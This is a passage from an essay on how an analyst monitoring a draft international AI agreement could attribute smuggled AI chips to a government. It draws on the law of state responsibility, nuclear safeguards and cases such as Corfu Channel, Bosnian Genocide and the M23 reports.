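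The opinion helps a government less on two other points. The Chamber distinguished the responsibility to ensure from "direct obligations", which the state must perform itself, such as assisting the Seabed Authority. Filing a register is a direct obligation, because only the government can do it. Under V(3), each party "locates, inventories, and consolidates" all of its covered clusters within 120 days of entry into force. The word "ensures" doesn't appear, so this too is hard to read as only a responsibility to ensure. If the four servers turn out to have been in the building since before the agreement, the government apparently failed to do something it had promised to do itself.

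The analyst would also have less to prove than an accuser in a seabed case. The Law of the Sea Convention makes a sponsoring state liable only if damage occurred, a requirement the Chamber described as an exception to customary law. These clauses of the draft agreement have no such condition, so she would not have to show that anyone had trained a dangerous model on the diverted chips.

### Weak states and states of convenience

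A government with few inspectors might ask for an easier standard. The Chamber held that the general rules on a sponsoring state's responsibility apply equally to developed and developing countries. It warned that companies from developed countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in developing ones to get lighter regulation, and that sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. But it accepted that some direct obligations could vary with a state's capabilities, including the duty to take precautions when the scientific evidence is uncertain.

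The warning applies at least as well to chips, because a seabed contractor needs a government's sponsorship, whereas a chip trader needs only a registered company, a bank account and a warehouse. If the monitoring body excused every country with a small customs service, traders would have a reason to move to those countries. The body could still take a country's poverty into account when choosing a remedy.

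### Answering for the inventory

Nuclear safeguards rely much more heavily on accounting. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their inspection agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. A state accepts safeguards on all uranium, plutonium and similar material in peaceful activities within its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. The safeguards apply whether a ministry, a university or a private company owns the material.

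The state has to run a national accounting system for nuclear material, which the IAEA checks with its own measurements. The aim is to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to establish what the diverter wanted. They report how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is. If the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, its Board of Governors can act, although it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Missing evidence is therefore a problem for the state too, whereas under an obligation of conduct it is mainly a problem for the investigator.

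South Korea's undeclared experiments show how this works when a government says it did not know. In August 2004 South Korea informed the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of around 10 percent and a peak of 77 percent. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June 2004.

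Other undeclared work dated to the 1980s, when scientists produced about 154 kilograms of uranium metal. In 1982 they also dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly to study plutonium separation. South Korea's inventory listing of May 31, 1982 placed the assembly in the reactor core, although the scientists had dissolved it that April and May. This is similar to a chip register that still lists a server after someone has taken it away.

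The authorities said that all of these experiments took place without the government's knowledge or authorization, and that only the president of the institute had authorized the laser work, which involved some 14 scientists. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* gives a similar account, in which the South Korean institute kept the enrichment secret from the science ministry until late June 2004 and the ministry breached the safeguards agreement out of ignorance.

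There were reasons to be skeptical. The IAEA found plutonium in samples from a South Korean research reactor site in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the separation experiment until March 2004. It also refused visits to the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and kept insisting that the laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. But a ministry that believed its scientists might have done the same, so the refusals don't prove that officials knew.

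The IAEA did not have to settle this before it made a finding. It wrote that it would investigate the authorization of the laser experiments further, but it concluded in the same report that "the ROK" (the Republic of Korea) had conducted the activities and failed to report them. It listed only failures to make reports that the safeguards agreement required, on nuclear material, waste and the design of facilities. The list does not include the refused visits, which the IAEA had requested as a "transparency measure".

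On November 26, 2004, the Board of Governors agreed that South Korea's failure to report was "of serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). It noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no indication of continuing experiments, and it welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and cooperation. It took no position on whether the government had known. The IAEA must report findings of noncompliance to the UN Security Council, according to Arms Control Today. The Board described a failure to report without using the word "noncompliance", and it did not refer South Korea to the Council, despite widespread speculation that it would.

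This precedent is useful, but the institute was state-funded, so South Korea had a harder time distancing itself from the scientists than a government would from smugglers. The duty to report did not depend on that funding, however, and would also have applied to uranium in a private company's laboratory.

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. Some discrepancy is normal with nuclear material, because factories lose small amounts in pipes and waste and every measurement has a margin of error. Chips are counted in whole units, so rounding can't explain a count that is eight short.

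The draft agreement is weaker than the nuclear model on small quantities. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material, but each country's exempt material may not exceed fixed totals, such as ten metric tons of natural uranium. The draft agreement automatically exempts sets of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents and has no national limit. A country could have 10,000 of these sets with no entry in its register, and the analyst would have no figure to compare them with.

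### The sending, receiving and transit states

A smuggled server usually crosses several jurisdictions, and the analyst has to ask about the obligations of each government separately.

The sending state has the clearest duties if it is a party. A shipment abroad needs notice and approval under V(6), and if the servers came from a declared cluster, the state's next register has to show that they have gone. If the monitoring body approved the shipment and the approved buyer diverted the servers after receiving them, the sending state has done what it promised. If the servers left without approval, the export was illegal, and the analyst still needs to find out whether officials arranged it or could have stopped it.

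The receiving state must coordinate with the monitoring body on routing, custody and receipt. Once the servers arrive, it must also keep them in a declared facility if they form a covered cluster. It can fairly say that it did not know about a shipment nobody had reported to it.

The draft agreement has no rule for servers that leave one party and never reach the other. It requires both governments to coordinate but does not specify when responsibility passes between them. Nuclear safeguards handle this better because they end in the sending state only when the recipient state has assumed responsibility for the exported material, and the IAEA records each transfer. EU Monitor describes a similar principle for protecting nuclear material against theft, which keeps a state responsible during international transport until another state has properly taken over. With such a rule for chips, the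 analyst could look up which government was responsible for a lost server on any given day.

Transit states, where a shipment only changes ships or planes, are the weakest point in the draft agreement. V(6) refers to "sending and receiving Parties" and assigns no task to a country in between. Monitoring sales under V(2) would not catch chips that pass through a country without being sold there. *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* offers a simple remedy by requiring one state to identify the expected transit countries and inform them in advance. Advance notice would help customs officers, and it would also help the analyst, because a transit government that had received it could not claim ignorance of the shipment.

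V(1) may give a transit state more to do than the drafters intended. Their example of a covered cluster is three servers "residing in the same building", and the servers need not be plugged in. Three crated H100 servers in an airport warehouse would qualify, so the transit state would have to ensure that the warehouse was a declared facility. But Article VI requires the monitoring body to track new chips until they are installed in declared clusters, which implies that new chips in transit are not yet part of one. An analyst should not base an accusation on the warehouse argument alone.

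### A hub outside the agreement

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. If a chip is traced to a trading company in a country that never joined the agreement, that country's government has not breached it, even if its ministers encouraged the trade. The government would also not be responsible for helping a member state breach the agreement. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly assists another is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself.

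The analyst therefore has to look at the parties on either side of the hub. The draft agreement sets a presumption of denial for sales to states outside it, so the analyst should first check whether the monitoring body made an exception. If it did not, the questions about the sending state are the same as before. The party where the chips end up must explain why they are not in its register. Neighbors that noticed the traffic and did not report it have probably broken no rule, because parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI activities in countries outside the agreement.

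Suppliers can ask a state outside the agreement to make promises of its own. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, set conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, including that the supplied material not be diverted to nuclear weapons (NPT Review Conference, 2000). If a hub accepted a similar condition for chips and then ignored it, it would break its promise to the supplier, and the supplier could stop selling to it.

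A government outside the agreement can also accept inspections under a separate arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan under an AI agreement, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. For other hubs, the coalition could reduce the problem by sending fewer chips abroad. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that concentrating chips in a few countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

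A panel monitoring a Security Council embargo rarely has this problem, because the Council's decisions bind every UN member. The Darfur embargo, for example, requires all states to take the necessary measures to prevent the supply of arms by their nationals, from their territories, or on ships and aircraft flying their flags. Countries that sell the weapons and countries the weapons pass through therefore have the same duty, and a government cannot avoid it by declining to join the embargo. Because the duty is to take measures, a panel that traces a rifle to a port must still examine what the port's government did to prevent the shipment.

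The UN Security Council could in principle extend an AI agreement's export rules to all states. It did something comparable for weapons of mass destruction in 2004, when resolution 1540 required all states to maintain export and transshipment controls over related materials. But a binding resolution on chips would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia, France or Britain could block it even if the United States and China agreed. Without such a resolution or a separate promise from the hub's government, the analyst can report what happened in a hub outside the agreement, but not that its government breached the agreement.

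## Whether the government itself acted

An analyst who relies on the narrow reading of VI(4) has to show that whoever moved the server was acting for the government. Whether they were also matters under V(1), because the argument that "ensures" means only adequate efforts concerns clusters hidden by private people. A government that hides its own cluster can hardly claim that it made adequate efforts to prevent this.

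The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set out whose conduct counts as the state's. The table lists the rules relevant to a chip purchase.

| Article | Whose conduct | What the analyst has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state organ, such as a ministry, army unit, court or provincial government | The organ or official acted in an official capacity |
| 5 | A body outside the state's structure to which the law gives some governmental authority | The body was using that authority in this instance |
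| 7 | An organ or empowered body "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions" | It was still acting in its official capacity |
| 8 | Private persons or companies | They were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they did this |
| 11 | Anybody | The state later "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own" |
| 16 | Another state, which commits the breach | The assisting state knew the circumstances, meant to help, and would have broken its own obligations by doing the same thing |

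A state is not responsible for the actions of people outside these categories unless it has specifically agreed to be. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, makes each party responsible for what its private companies do in space. A chip agreement could include a similar rule, but the draft agreement does not.

The Commission's commentary quotes a strict test from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which was set up to settle disputes after the Iranian revolution of 1979. To attribute an act to a state, one has to "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". If a trace ends at a shell company with unknown owners, the analyst can't identify the actors or their association with a state.

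### A ministry laboratory and a public university

A laboratory inside a defense or science ministry is the easiest case. It is a state organ, so a purchase it makes in an official capacity is the state's purchase, even if a junior official made it without the minister's knowledge. The government cannot excuse the purchase as an ordinary commercial deal, because a contract that a state organ signs is an act of the state.

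Provincial governments are also organs of the state. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national on death row in Arizona. The court added that Arizona's governor had to comply with the United States' international undertakings. So if a province buys undeclared servers, the national government can't defend itself by saying that its constitution gives it no say over provincial purchasing.

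A public university is harder to classify. If domestic law makes it a state organ, the analyst doesn't need to look further. If the law doesn't address its status, or provides that it isn't an organ, the analyst has to look at how the university works in practice, because a state can't avoid responsibility for a body that in fact acts as its organ just by denying it that status.

Many universities will not be state organs on either basis, which leaves Article 5. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. Its guards' use of those powers counts as an act of the state, but its ticket sales and purchases of carriages do not. A university buying servers for its physics department looks much more like the railway buying carriages than policing its trains, even if the law has given the university some public powers, such as licensing doctors. The Chinese tenders that C4ADS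 found would raise this problem.

The answer could change if a government decree put the university in charge of a national computing center and of allocating its capacity to ministries. According to the Commission, the relevant factors are the content of a body's powers, how and why the state conferred them, and how far the body is accountable to the government for their use. Buying chips for that center would be part of a public function, and I expect a government would have trouble calling the purchase private.

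### Why state ownership is not enough

Suppose the buyer is a cloud company wholly owned by the state. International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, so the company's acts are not the government's, even if the government founded it by special statute. The Commission says that the state's share of the capital, its ownership of the assets and the presence or absence of executive control do not decide the matter.

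There are practical reasons for this rule. States own airlines, banks and oil companies that do ordinary business, and a government with a large public sector would otherwise answer for far more conduct than one that had privatized the same firms. The obvious objection is that a government could do its smuggling through a company it owns. The law's answer is to look for a link between the state and the particular act:

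- The company was exercising public powers when it acted, so Article 5 applies.
- The state used its ownership or control specifically to achieve the result in question, so Article 8 applies.
- The company was a mere device for fraud or evasion, so the separation between company and owner gives no protection.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal applied this reasoning when Iran's state-owned oil company seized an American contractor's property. There was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure, so the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to the state. In other cases, the tribunal found that the state had used its control of a company to obtain a particular result, and it attributed the company's conduct to the state.

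A ministry letter naming the consignment would be useful evidence in the cloud company's case, as would a board minute recording that the government's representative insisted on the purchase. A general instruction is weaker evidence, because a ministry that tells the company to open a data center by June does not normally take on the risk that the company will fill it with smuggled servers. The Commission would ask whether the unlawful act "was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". If the ministry demanded 5,000 chips when it had approved the transfer of only 1,000, the smuggling begins to look like part of the mission.

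A private firm with state investors is even further from the state. A public fund with a fifth of the shares may have a board seat and know a lot about the firm, but it usually cannot order a purchase on its own. To conclude that the government itself acted, the analyst would need evidence that officials gave instructions outside the boardroom.

### The bribed customs officer

Suppose a customs officer takes $20,000 to release four crates of servers without opening them. His government has forbidden this and would jail him for it. Under Article 7, his act is still an act of the state, and the Commission mentions bribe-taking as conduct the article covers.

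In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to a barracks when he did not pay, and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them. The rule is this strict partly because of problems of evidence. Spain's government argued in 1898 that without it there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. An analyst who has a customs stamp but no access to the ministry's files faces the same problem.

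The rule does not cover private conduct. A customs officer who drives a van of smuggled servers on his day off is acting privately. If he sells the inspection schedule to a trader, the case is arguable, because he has the schedule only through his job but needs no official power to pass it on.

Attributing the officer's conduct to the state also doesn't settle which obligation, if any, the state breached. The officer released someone else's crates rather than selling or transferring chips, so VI(4), read narrowly, may not apply. V(2) requires reasonable efforts, and his government could cite its audits and prosecutions as evidence of them. If another government paid the bribe, it may also be responsible for the officer's conduct.

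### Instructions, direction and control

Under Article 8, a private broker's purchase can be attributed to the state. The Commission considers any one of instructions, direction or control sufficient, but whichever applies must relate to the conduct that breached the obligation. Instructions are the simplest to apply. If an intelligence service hires a trader to bring in 40 servers, the purchase is attributed to the state even though trading in servers is not a governmental activity.

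Control is more contentious. The ICJ set out its test in *Nicaragua* (1986), which concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed against Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support and for the operations in which its agents took part. It declined to attribute everything the contras did to the United States, even though they depended heavily on American help. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the violations occurred.

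The ICJ kept to this test when Bosnia sued Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, and withdrawing it would have greatly constrained their options. The court nevertheless did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. It first considered whether the killers were Serbian organs, or so completely dependent on Serbia that they amounted to organs, and then whether Serbia had instructed them or effectively controlled the operation. It required fully conclusive evidence because the charge was so grave. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007), in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, explain that Serbia was responsible for breaching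 a separate duty to prevent the genocide.

A looser test comes from the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In its 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the tribunal had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. It held that "overall control" of an organized group was enough. Financing and equipping the group was not sufficient. The state also had to help plan and supervise its military operations, but it did not have to direct each one. *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, from the case-law database of the tribunal's successor court, IRMCT, reproduces the tribunal's reasoning that members of such a group normally obey a chain of command, so whoever controls the group as a whole controls its members.

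Bosnia relied on this test in 2007, but the ICJ rejected it for questions of state responsibility. The court noted that the tribunal tried individuals, and it objected that overall control would make states responsible for conduct too far removed from their own. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) examines that reasoning. Cassese had been one of the Tadić judges and still defended their test.

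For example, a ministry might pay most of a trading firm's budget, choose its director and approve its annual plan, and the firm might smuggle 40 servers. The ministry helps to plan the firm's business, which resembles overall control, but under the ICJ's test the analyst would also have to connect the ministry to the purchase or shipment of those servers.

The Tadić test would probably not help the analyst much, because the tribunal confined it to groups with a military-style hierarchy. For individuals and looser groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions. A trading firm has a manager and employees, but they can refuse an order or resign, which a militia's fighters mostly can't. The analyst would be wise to look for evidence about the consignment whichever test she prefers.

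A fair criticism of the effective control test is that it makes it easier for governments to avoid responsibility by keeping their orders vague. An official who says "get the chips and don't tell me how" may leave no evidence that would satisfy the ICJ. But a looser test would make every conditional subsidy potential evidence of cheating, and a government that merely ignored the diversion can be charged separately with failing to prevent it.

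### Rwanda and the M23

Sanctions panels use the language of control more freely than courts do. One example concerns the M23, a mainly Tutsi rebel group that has seized large areas of eastern Congo. In a single paragraph of its *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2024), the UN panel for Congo claimed that the Rwandan army's support for the M23's conquests was a sanctionable act, that the army's deployment in Congo violated that country's sovereignty, and that Rwanda was also answerable for what the rebels did because its army had "de facto control and direction" over their operations.

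The evidence for the army's presence is strong. The experts cited authenticated photographs, drone footage, videos, testimony and intelligence. They estimated conservatively that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in three territories of North Kivu province, compared with about 3,000 M23 fighters. At least 1,000 of the soldiers crossed the border in January 2024. A large Rwandan column reached the town of Rwindi in March, a day before the M23 did. The experts also documented guided 120mm mortar shells and a mobile air defense system, which security and intelligence sources said the Rwandan army was operating.

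These findings support the first two claims without any test of control, because an army is a state organ and its acts are the state's under Article 4. The third claim requires proof of control. M23 fighters and two Rwandan officers told the experts that the group could fight on several fronts only with Rwandan military and strategic support, but such dependence was not enough in *Nicaragua*. The experts also named Rwandan officers involved in planning or commanding operations in Congo, which is closer to the control required. However, they reported that the M23 was under the overall military command of its own leader, Sultani Makenga.

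The UN Group of Experts cited no article or judgment for the third claim and did not choose between the tests. The Group's wording covers everything the M23 did, while the ICJ's test would cover only operations that Rwanda directed or effectively controlled. The joint offensives could well meet that test, but a tax that M23 officials collected in a village on their own initiative is less likely to. The finding is adequate for a sanctions committee, since support alone is sanctionable, but a monitoring body that accused a treaty party would have to be more precise.

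The experts were more cautious about Uganda. They found that "certain" officials of its army and military intelligence had actively supported the M23, but drew no conclusion about Uganda's liability. Under Articles 4 and 7, support that those officials gave in their official capacity would count as Uganda's act even if the president had forbidden it.

Rwanda has denied backing the M23, and still did so in January 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Rebels Plan to Occupy Mineral-Rich Congo Region, UN Experts Warn* (2025). When AFP asked about the 2024 report, government spokesperson Yolande Makolo replied that Congo had "consistently threatened war on Rwanda" and that Rwanda "will continue to defend itself", according to eNCA (2024). Her reply offers a possible justification for using force but does not address the evidence on who commanded the rebels.

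A later report contained more useful evidence. Reuters obtained it before publication, and The Citizen carried the story as *Rwanda exercises command and control over M23 rebels, say UN experts*. The M23 took the mining town of Walikale in March 2025 and left the next month. According to Okaz, the experts concluded that it withdrew on direct instructions from the Rwandan government. If so, this ties an instruction to a particular operation, as the ICJ's test requires. The equivalent for chips would be proof that a ministry told a broker to cancel a shipment and that the broker complied.

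### Adopting the conduct, or helping another state

A government can also become responsible for a diversion by adopting it afterward. The ICJ did not treat the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The court treated the occupation as Iran's act from that point.

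Under Article 11, the state has to accept the conduct as its own, clearly and unequivocally, in words or by its actions. Approval is not enough, so a minister's praise for chip smugglers does not mean the state has adopted their shipments. A government that discovers 30 undeclared servers in a private warehouse, refuses to declare them and assigns them to a national AI project has probably adopted the concealment of the cluster. From then on, it is also breaking the agreement through its own officials.

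A government's political statement after the event may not be an admission of responsibility. In June 2005, after Belgrade television showed a paramilitary unit murdering six Bosnian Muslim prisoners, the Council of Ministers issued a declaration that Bosnia presented as an admission of responsibility for Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice held that the declaration was political and that the ministers clearly had not intended it as an admission.

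Article 16 applies when the wrongdoer is another state. If one party's army runs an undeclared cluster and a second party's export office knowingly issues false papers for the servers, the second party is responsible for its help but not for the cluster. Its help must have contributed significantly but need not have been essential. The analyst would have to prove that the export office knew what the servers were for and meant to assist, which is hard to do from paperwork. If the cluster belonged to a private smuggler, Article 16 would not apply, and she would instead ask whether issuing false papers breached the second party's own obligations.

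### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory at Kahuta for about 25 years, until 2001. He also led a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with a middleman in Dubai, a factory in Malaysia and suppliers in several other countries. The network began to collapse in October 2003, when Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts on board.

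On February 4, 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that the government had authorized none of it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan maintained that Khan and a few associates had acted on their own, but it never let foreign investigators question him directly. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and claimed that the army had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000. Musharraf's side denied this claim.

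Nobody has publicly proved that a Pakistani head of government or army chief approved the sales. There are grounds for suspicion, since the army guarded Kahuta and Pakistan was buying missile technology from North Korea in the same period. Pakistani officials have said that Pakistan paid cash for the missiles.

Article 7 makes it unnecessary to settle much of this dispute. Khan was the director of Kahuta, a state laboratory, and Musharraf said in 2005 that Khan had sent centrifuges to North Korea. If Khan took them from the laboratory's stock and used his position to get them out of the country, then he, like the officers in the Caire case, used means that he had only because of his office. The transfer would then be Pakistan's act even if Khan's televised account was completely true.

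The Libyan parts are harder to attribute. Private firms made many of them abroad, and customers paid middlemen. Khan contributed knowledge, contacts and a reputation he owed to his post, but a retired director would have had them too. An analyst might reasonably attribute the centrifuges from Kahuta to Pakistan and leave the Malaysian parts unattributed, which is one reason to trace each consignment separately.

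Pakistan would still not be responsible under Article 2, whose second condition is a breach of an international obligation. Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires states to control such exports, only in April 2004, so it is difficult to name an obligation that the earlier sales breached. The result could be quite different under a chip agreement. If the director of a party's national computing laboratory sold servers from the laboratory's inventory, the party would have transferred chips without authorization under VI(4), whether or not any minister knew.

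The pardon did not amount to adoption under Article 11, because it forgave Khan's acts without claiming them as the state's own. Musharraf's statement about North Korea acknowledged a fact without accepting responsibility for it. However, Khan's sales went on for more than a decade, and the Commission notes that the distinction between an official's unauthorized acts and his private ones may not matter when the conduct is so systematic or recurrent that the state "knew or ought to have known" of it and should have stopped it.

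## Whether the government failed to prevent the diversion

In many cases the analyst will find no official who ordered the purchase and no ministry that controlled the broker. The government may still have broken its own duty to prevent diversion. Under the draft agreement, that duty is in V(2), which requires reasonable efforts, and probably also in V(1), if "ensures" means adequate efforts rather than a guarantee. A smuggled server can turn up in a country whose officials tried hard or in one whose officials did nothing, so she has to look at what they did. Four questions help her do that:

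1. Did the government know about the diversion, or should it have known?
2. Could it have done something about it?
3. Did it have adequate laws, and did it enforce them?
4. What did it do once somebody told it?

International judges have dealt with these questions separately, in cases about sea mines, gunrunning, genocide, river pollution and fishing, but no court has combined them into one test.

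To find that the government tolerated the diversion, the analyst has to prove that it actually knew. But a government that knew nothing because it had no law on chip sales or never sent an inspector still failed to prevent the diversion, and she can find that failure without proving that anyone in the government had heard of these particular servers.

### What the government knew

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines there. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines, conniving with whoever had laid them, or at least knowing about them.

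The ICJ (1949) did not accept the graver accusations. Albania said it had no navy, and Britain hardly tried to prove that Albania had laid the mines itself. To prove connivance, Britain relied mainly on a witness who said he had seen two Yugoslav ships take on mines. The court found this evidence insufficient for such a serious charge and never learned who had laid the minefield.

The court nevertheless held Albania responsible, because it concluded that the Albanian government must have known. It refused to infer this from Albania's control of its territory alone. Such control does not prove that a state knew, or ought to have known, about every unlawful act on its land or in its waters, and does not shift the burden of proof to the state. But other governments may ask the state for an explanation, and it can't simply answer that it knows nothing. Its exclusive control also keeps outsiders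 from collecting direct evidence, so its accuser may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Much of the evidence concerned Albania's behavior. It had watched the channel closely, its coastal guns had fired toward British cruisers that May, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the November sweep, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, while Albania did not investigate them.

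The court also checked whether the lookouts could have seen the minelayers. Its experts estimated that laying the mines took two to two and a half hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 meters from the shore. On a moonless night, the experts sent out a motor vessel without lights, and observers at a coastal lookout post heard it at 1,800 meters and first saw it at 570.

An analyst can copy much of this method. She can find out how closely customs officers watched the airport, how many crates passed through it and how long they stayed in the warehouse. With the government's consent, inspectors could send a test consignment with similar paperwork through the same terminal to see whether anyone questions it. The result would be less reliable than the experiment at Corfu, because customs officers are likely to be more alert after a scandal. A crate of servers among thousands of lawful crates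 is also much easier to miss than a ship close to the shore.

She would then have to connect what the officers saw to what the government knew. At Corfu this was easy, because the lookouts had orders to report. If customs officers must report large server consignments to the ministry that implements the agreement, she can reasonably infer that the ministry heard about them. If no such instruction exists, the inference is weak, but the lack of one is evidence that the government's system was inadequate.

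Albania lost because it actually knew, so the ICJ's 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment is a better precedent for a government that only should have known. The court ruled that Serbia breached its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. According to Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, it found no evidence that Serbia's authorities could clearly foresee the genocide, but held that the hatred between Bosnian Serbs and Muslims should have alerted them to the possibility. For chips, a similar warning sign might be a sudden rise in server imports just after a neighboring hub tightened its checks. Officials who saw those figures should have suspected that some of the trade was illegal, even if nobody had named a company.

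### Whether it could have acted

Nicaragua successfully relied on its limited means in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), where the ICJ set out the effective control test. The United States had defended its conduct by accusing Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador. Nicaragua replied that it was a small, poor country with 750 kilometers of land borders, mostly mountains and jungle, and no modern detection equipment.

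The court accepted that arms had crossed Nicaragua to El Salvador until early 1981, but it found insufficient evidence that Nicaragua's government was responsible for this traffic. The evidence for later traffic was weak, even though the United States had used extensive resources to track movements by air, sea and land. El Salvador and Honduras had not stopped the alleged traffic either. The court reasoned that either the flow was smaller than the United States claimed, or smugglers were evading governments that wanted to stop them. If smugglers could evade the United States, they could evade Nicaragua, and Nicaragua could not reasonably be expected to show more diligence than the other three states combined.

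The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the United States was searching from outside, while Nicaragua could send police to an airstrip on its own soil. The court noted that members of Nicaragua's army sympathized with the rebels, which might explain why nobody looked very hard.

A chip hub would certainly make the same argument. The United States has a large export control bureaucracy, yet Epoch AI estimates that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents reached China, so the hub could ask why a small trading country should have caught what American investigators missed. The answer depends on which government was better placed to see the step in question. An American official sees an invoice to a distributor abroad, while the hub's officials can visit the distributor's warehouse and read its re-export declarations. Servers also usually travel with paperwork through airports and seaports,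 which are easier to monitor than a jungle border.

*Bosnian Genocide* also widens what counts as an ability to act. *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide* (Dworkin, 2007) explains that the court could not attribute the killers' acts to Serbia but held that Serbia had failed to use its influence over them. The court did not require proof that Serbian pressure would have worked. According to Law Times, it found a breach but declined to award reparations because nothing showed that the genocide had resulted from Serbia's inaction.

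Influence too weak for attribution can therefore still matter when deciding whether the government failed to prevent the diversion. If a public fund owns a fifth of a cloud company and has a seat on its board, the company's purchases are not acts of the state, but the fund's board member could have asked where the missing servers were. This argument is limited because the Genocide Convention concerns the gravest of crimes and V(1) covers only clusters in a party's own jurisdiction. A government that failed to restrain a friendly broker abroad would probably not breach V(1).

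A government also needs enough time to act. In the Corfu case, the court considered that the mines might have been laid only the night before the explosions, when a general warning to shipping might have been impossible. But a lookout post reported the British squadron about two hours before the first explosion, and nobody warned the ships. If a tip about smuggled servers arrives when the plane is already on the runway, customs officers may be unable to open the crates, but they can still call the next airport.

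### Whether it had laws and enforced them

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorized on the river between the two countries. The ICJ held that due diligence requires appropriate rules, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over public and private operators, such as monitoring them. A country that had a good chip law but no inspectors would not meet this standard.

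Illegal fishing is the closest parallel to private chip smuggling. A fishing boat registered in one country, its flag state, may fish illegally in the waters of another. West African states asked ITLOS (2015) how far the flag state is liable when this happens. The tribunal answered that the flag state is liable only if it has not taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to prevent such fishing, because the boat's violation is not in itself attributable to the state.

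The tribunal was fairly specific about these measures, and most of them have an equivalent for chips:

| What a flag state must do | What a party to a chip agreement could do |
|---|---|
| Prohibit its vessels from fishing in another state's waters without that state's permission | Prohibit companies from transferring chips without approval |
| Keep a register of ships and make sure that vessels carry proper markings | Keep a register of chips and check serial numbers against the hardware |
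| Set up mechanisms to monitor and secure compliance | Inspect dealers, warehouses and data centers |
| Impose penalties that deter violations and take away the profits | Impose fines or prison terms, and confiscate the proceeds of smuggling |
| Investigate reported violations, act where appropriate and inform the state that reported them | Investigate warnings and tell the monitoring body what it did |

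The parallel is imperfect because a chip, unlike a ship, has no flag state. The company that owns it may be registered in one country and store it in another, so the analyst has to examine each government's measures separately. The tribunal dealt with a similar overlap when it held that the coastal state has the primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing in its waters, but that other states still have obligations of their own.

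The tribunal also held that the frequency of illegal fishing is irrelevant to whether the flag state breached its duty. A government can therefore be in breach over a single server that left through a port with no controls, and may not be in breach over 50 servers that smugglers got past good controls. Frequency is still useful as evidence that officials knew about the diversion, because they are less likely to have overlooked the tenth diversion from the same warehouse than the first.

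If a hub is in the European Union, the analyst may have to ask whether the EU, rather than the member state, failed to prevent the diversion. The tribunal held that only the EU could be liable for breaching fishing agreements it had signed in place of its member states, in a field where it has exclusive competence. If the EU joined a chip agreement on the same basis, any liability for a lapse by customs officers in Rotterdam would fall on the EU, not the Netherlands.

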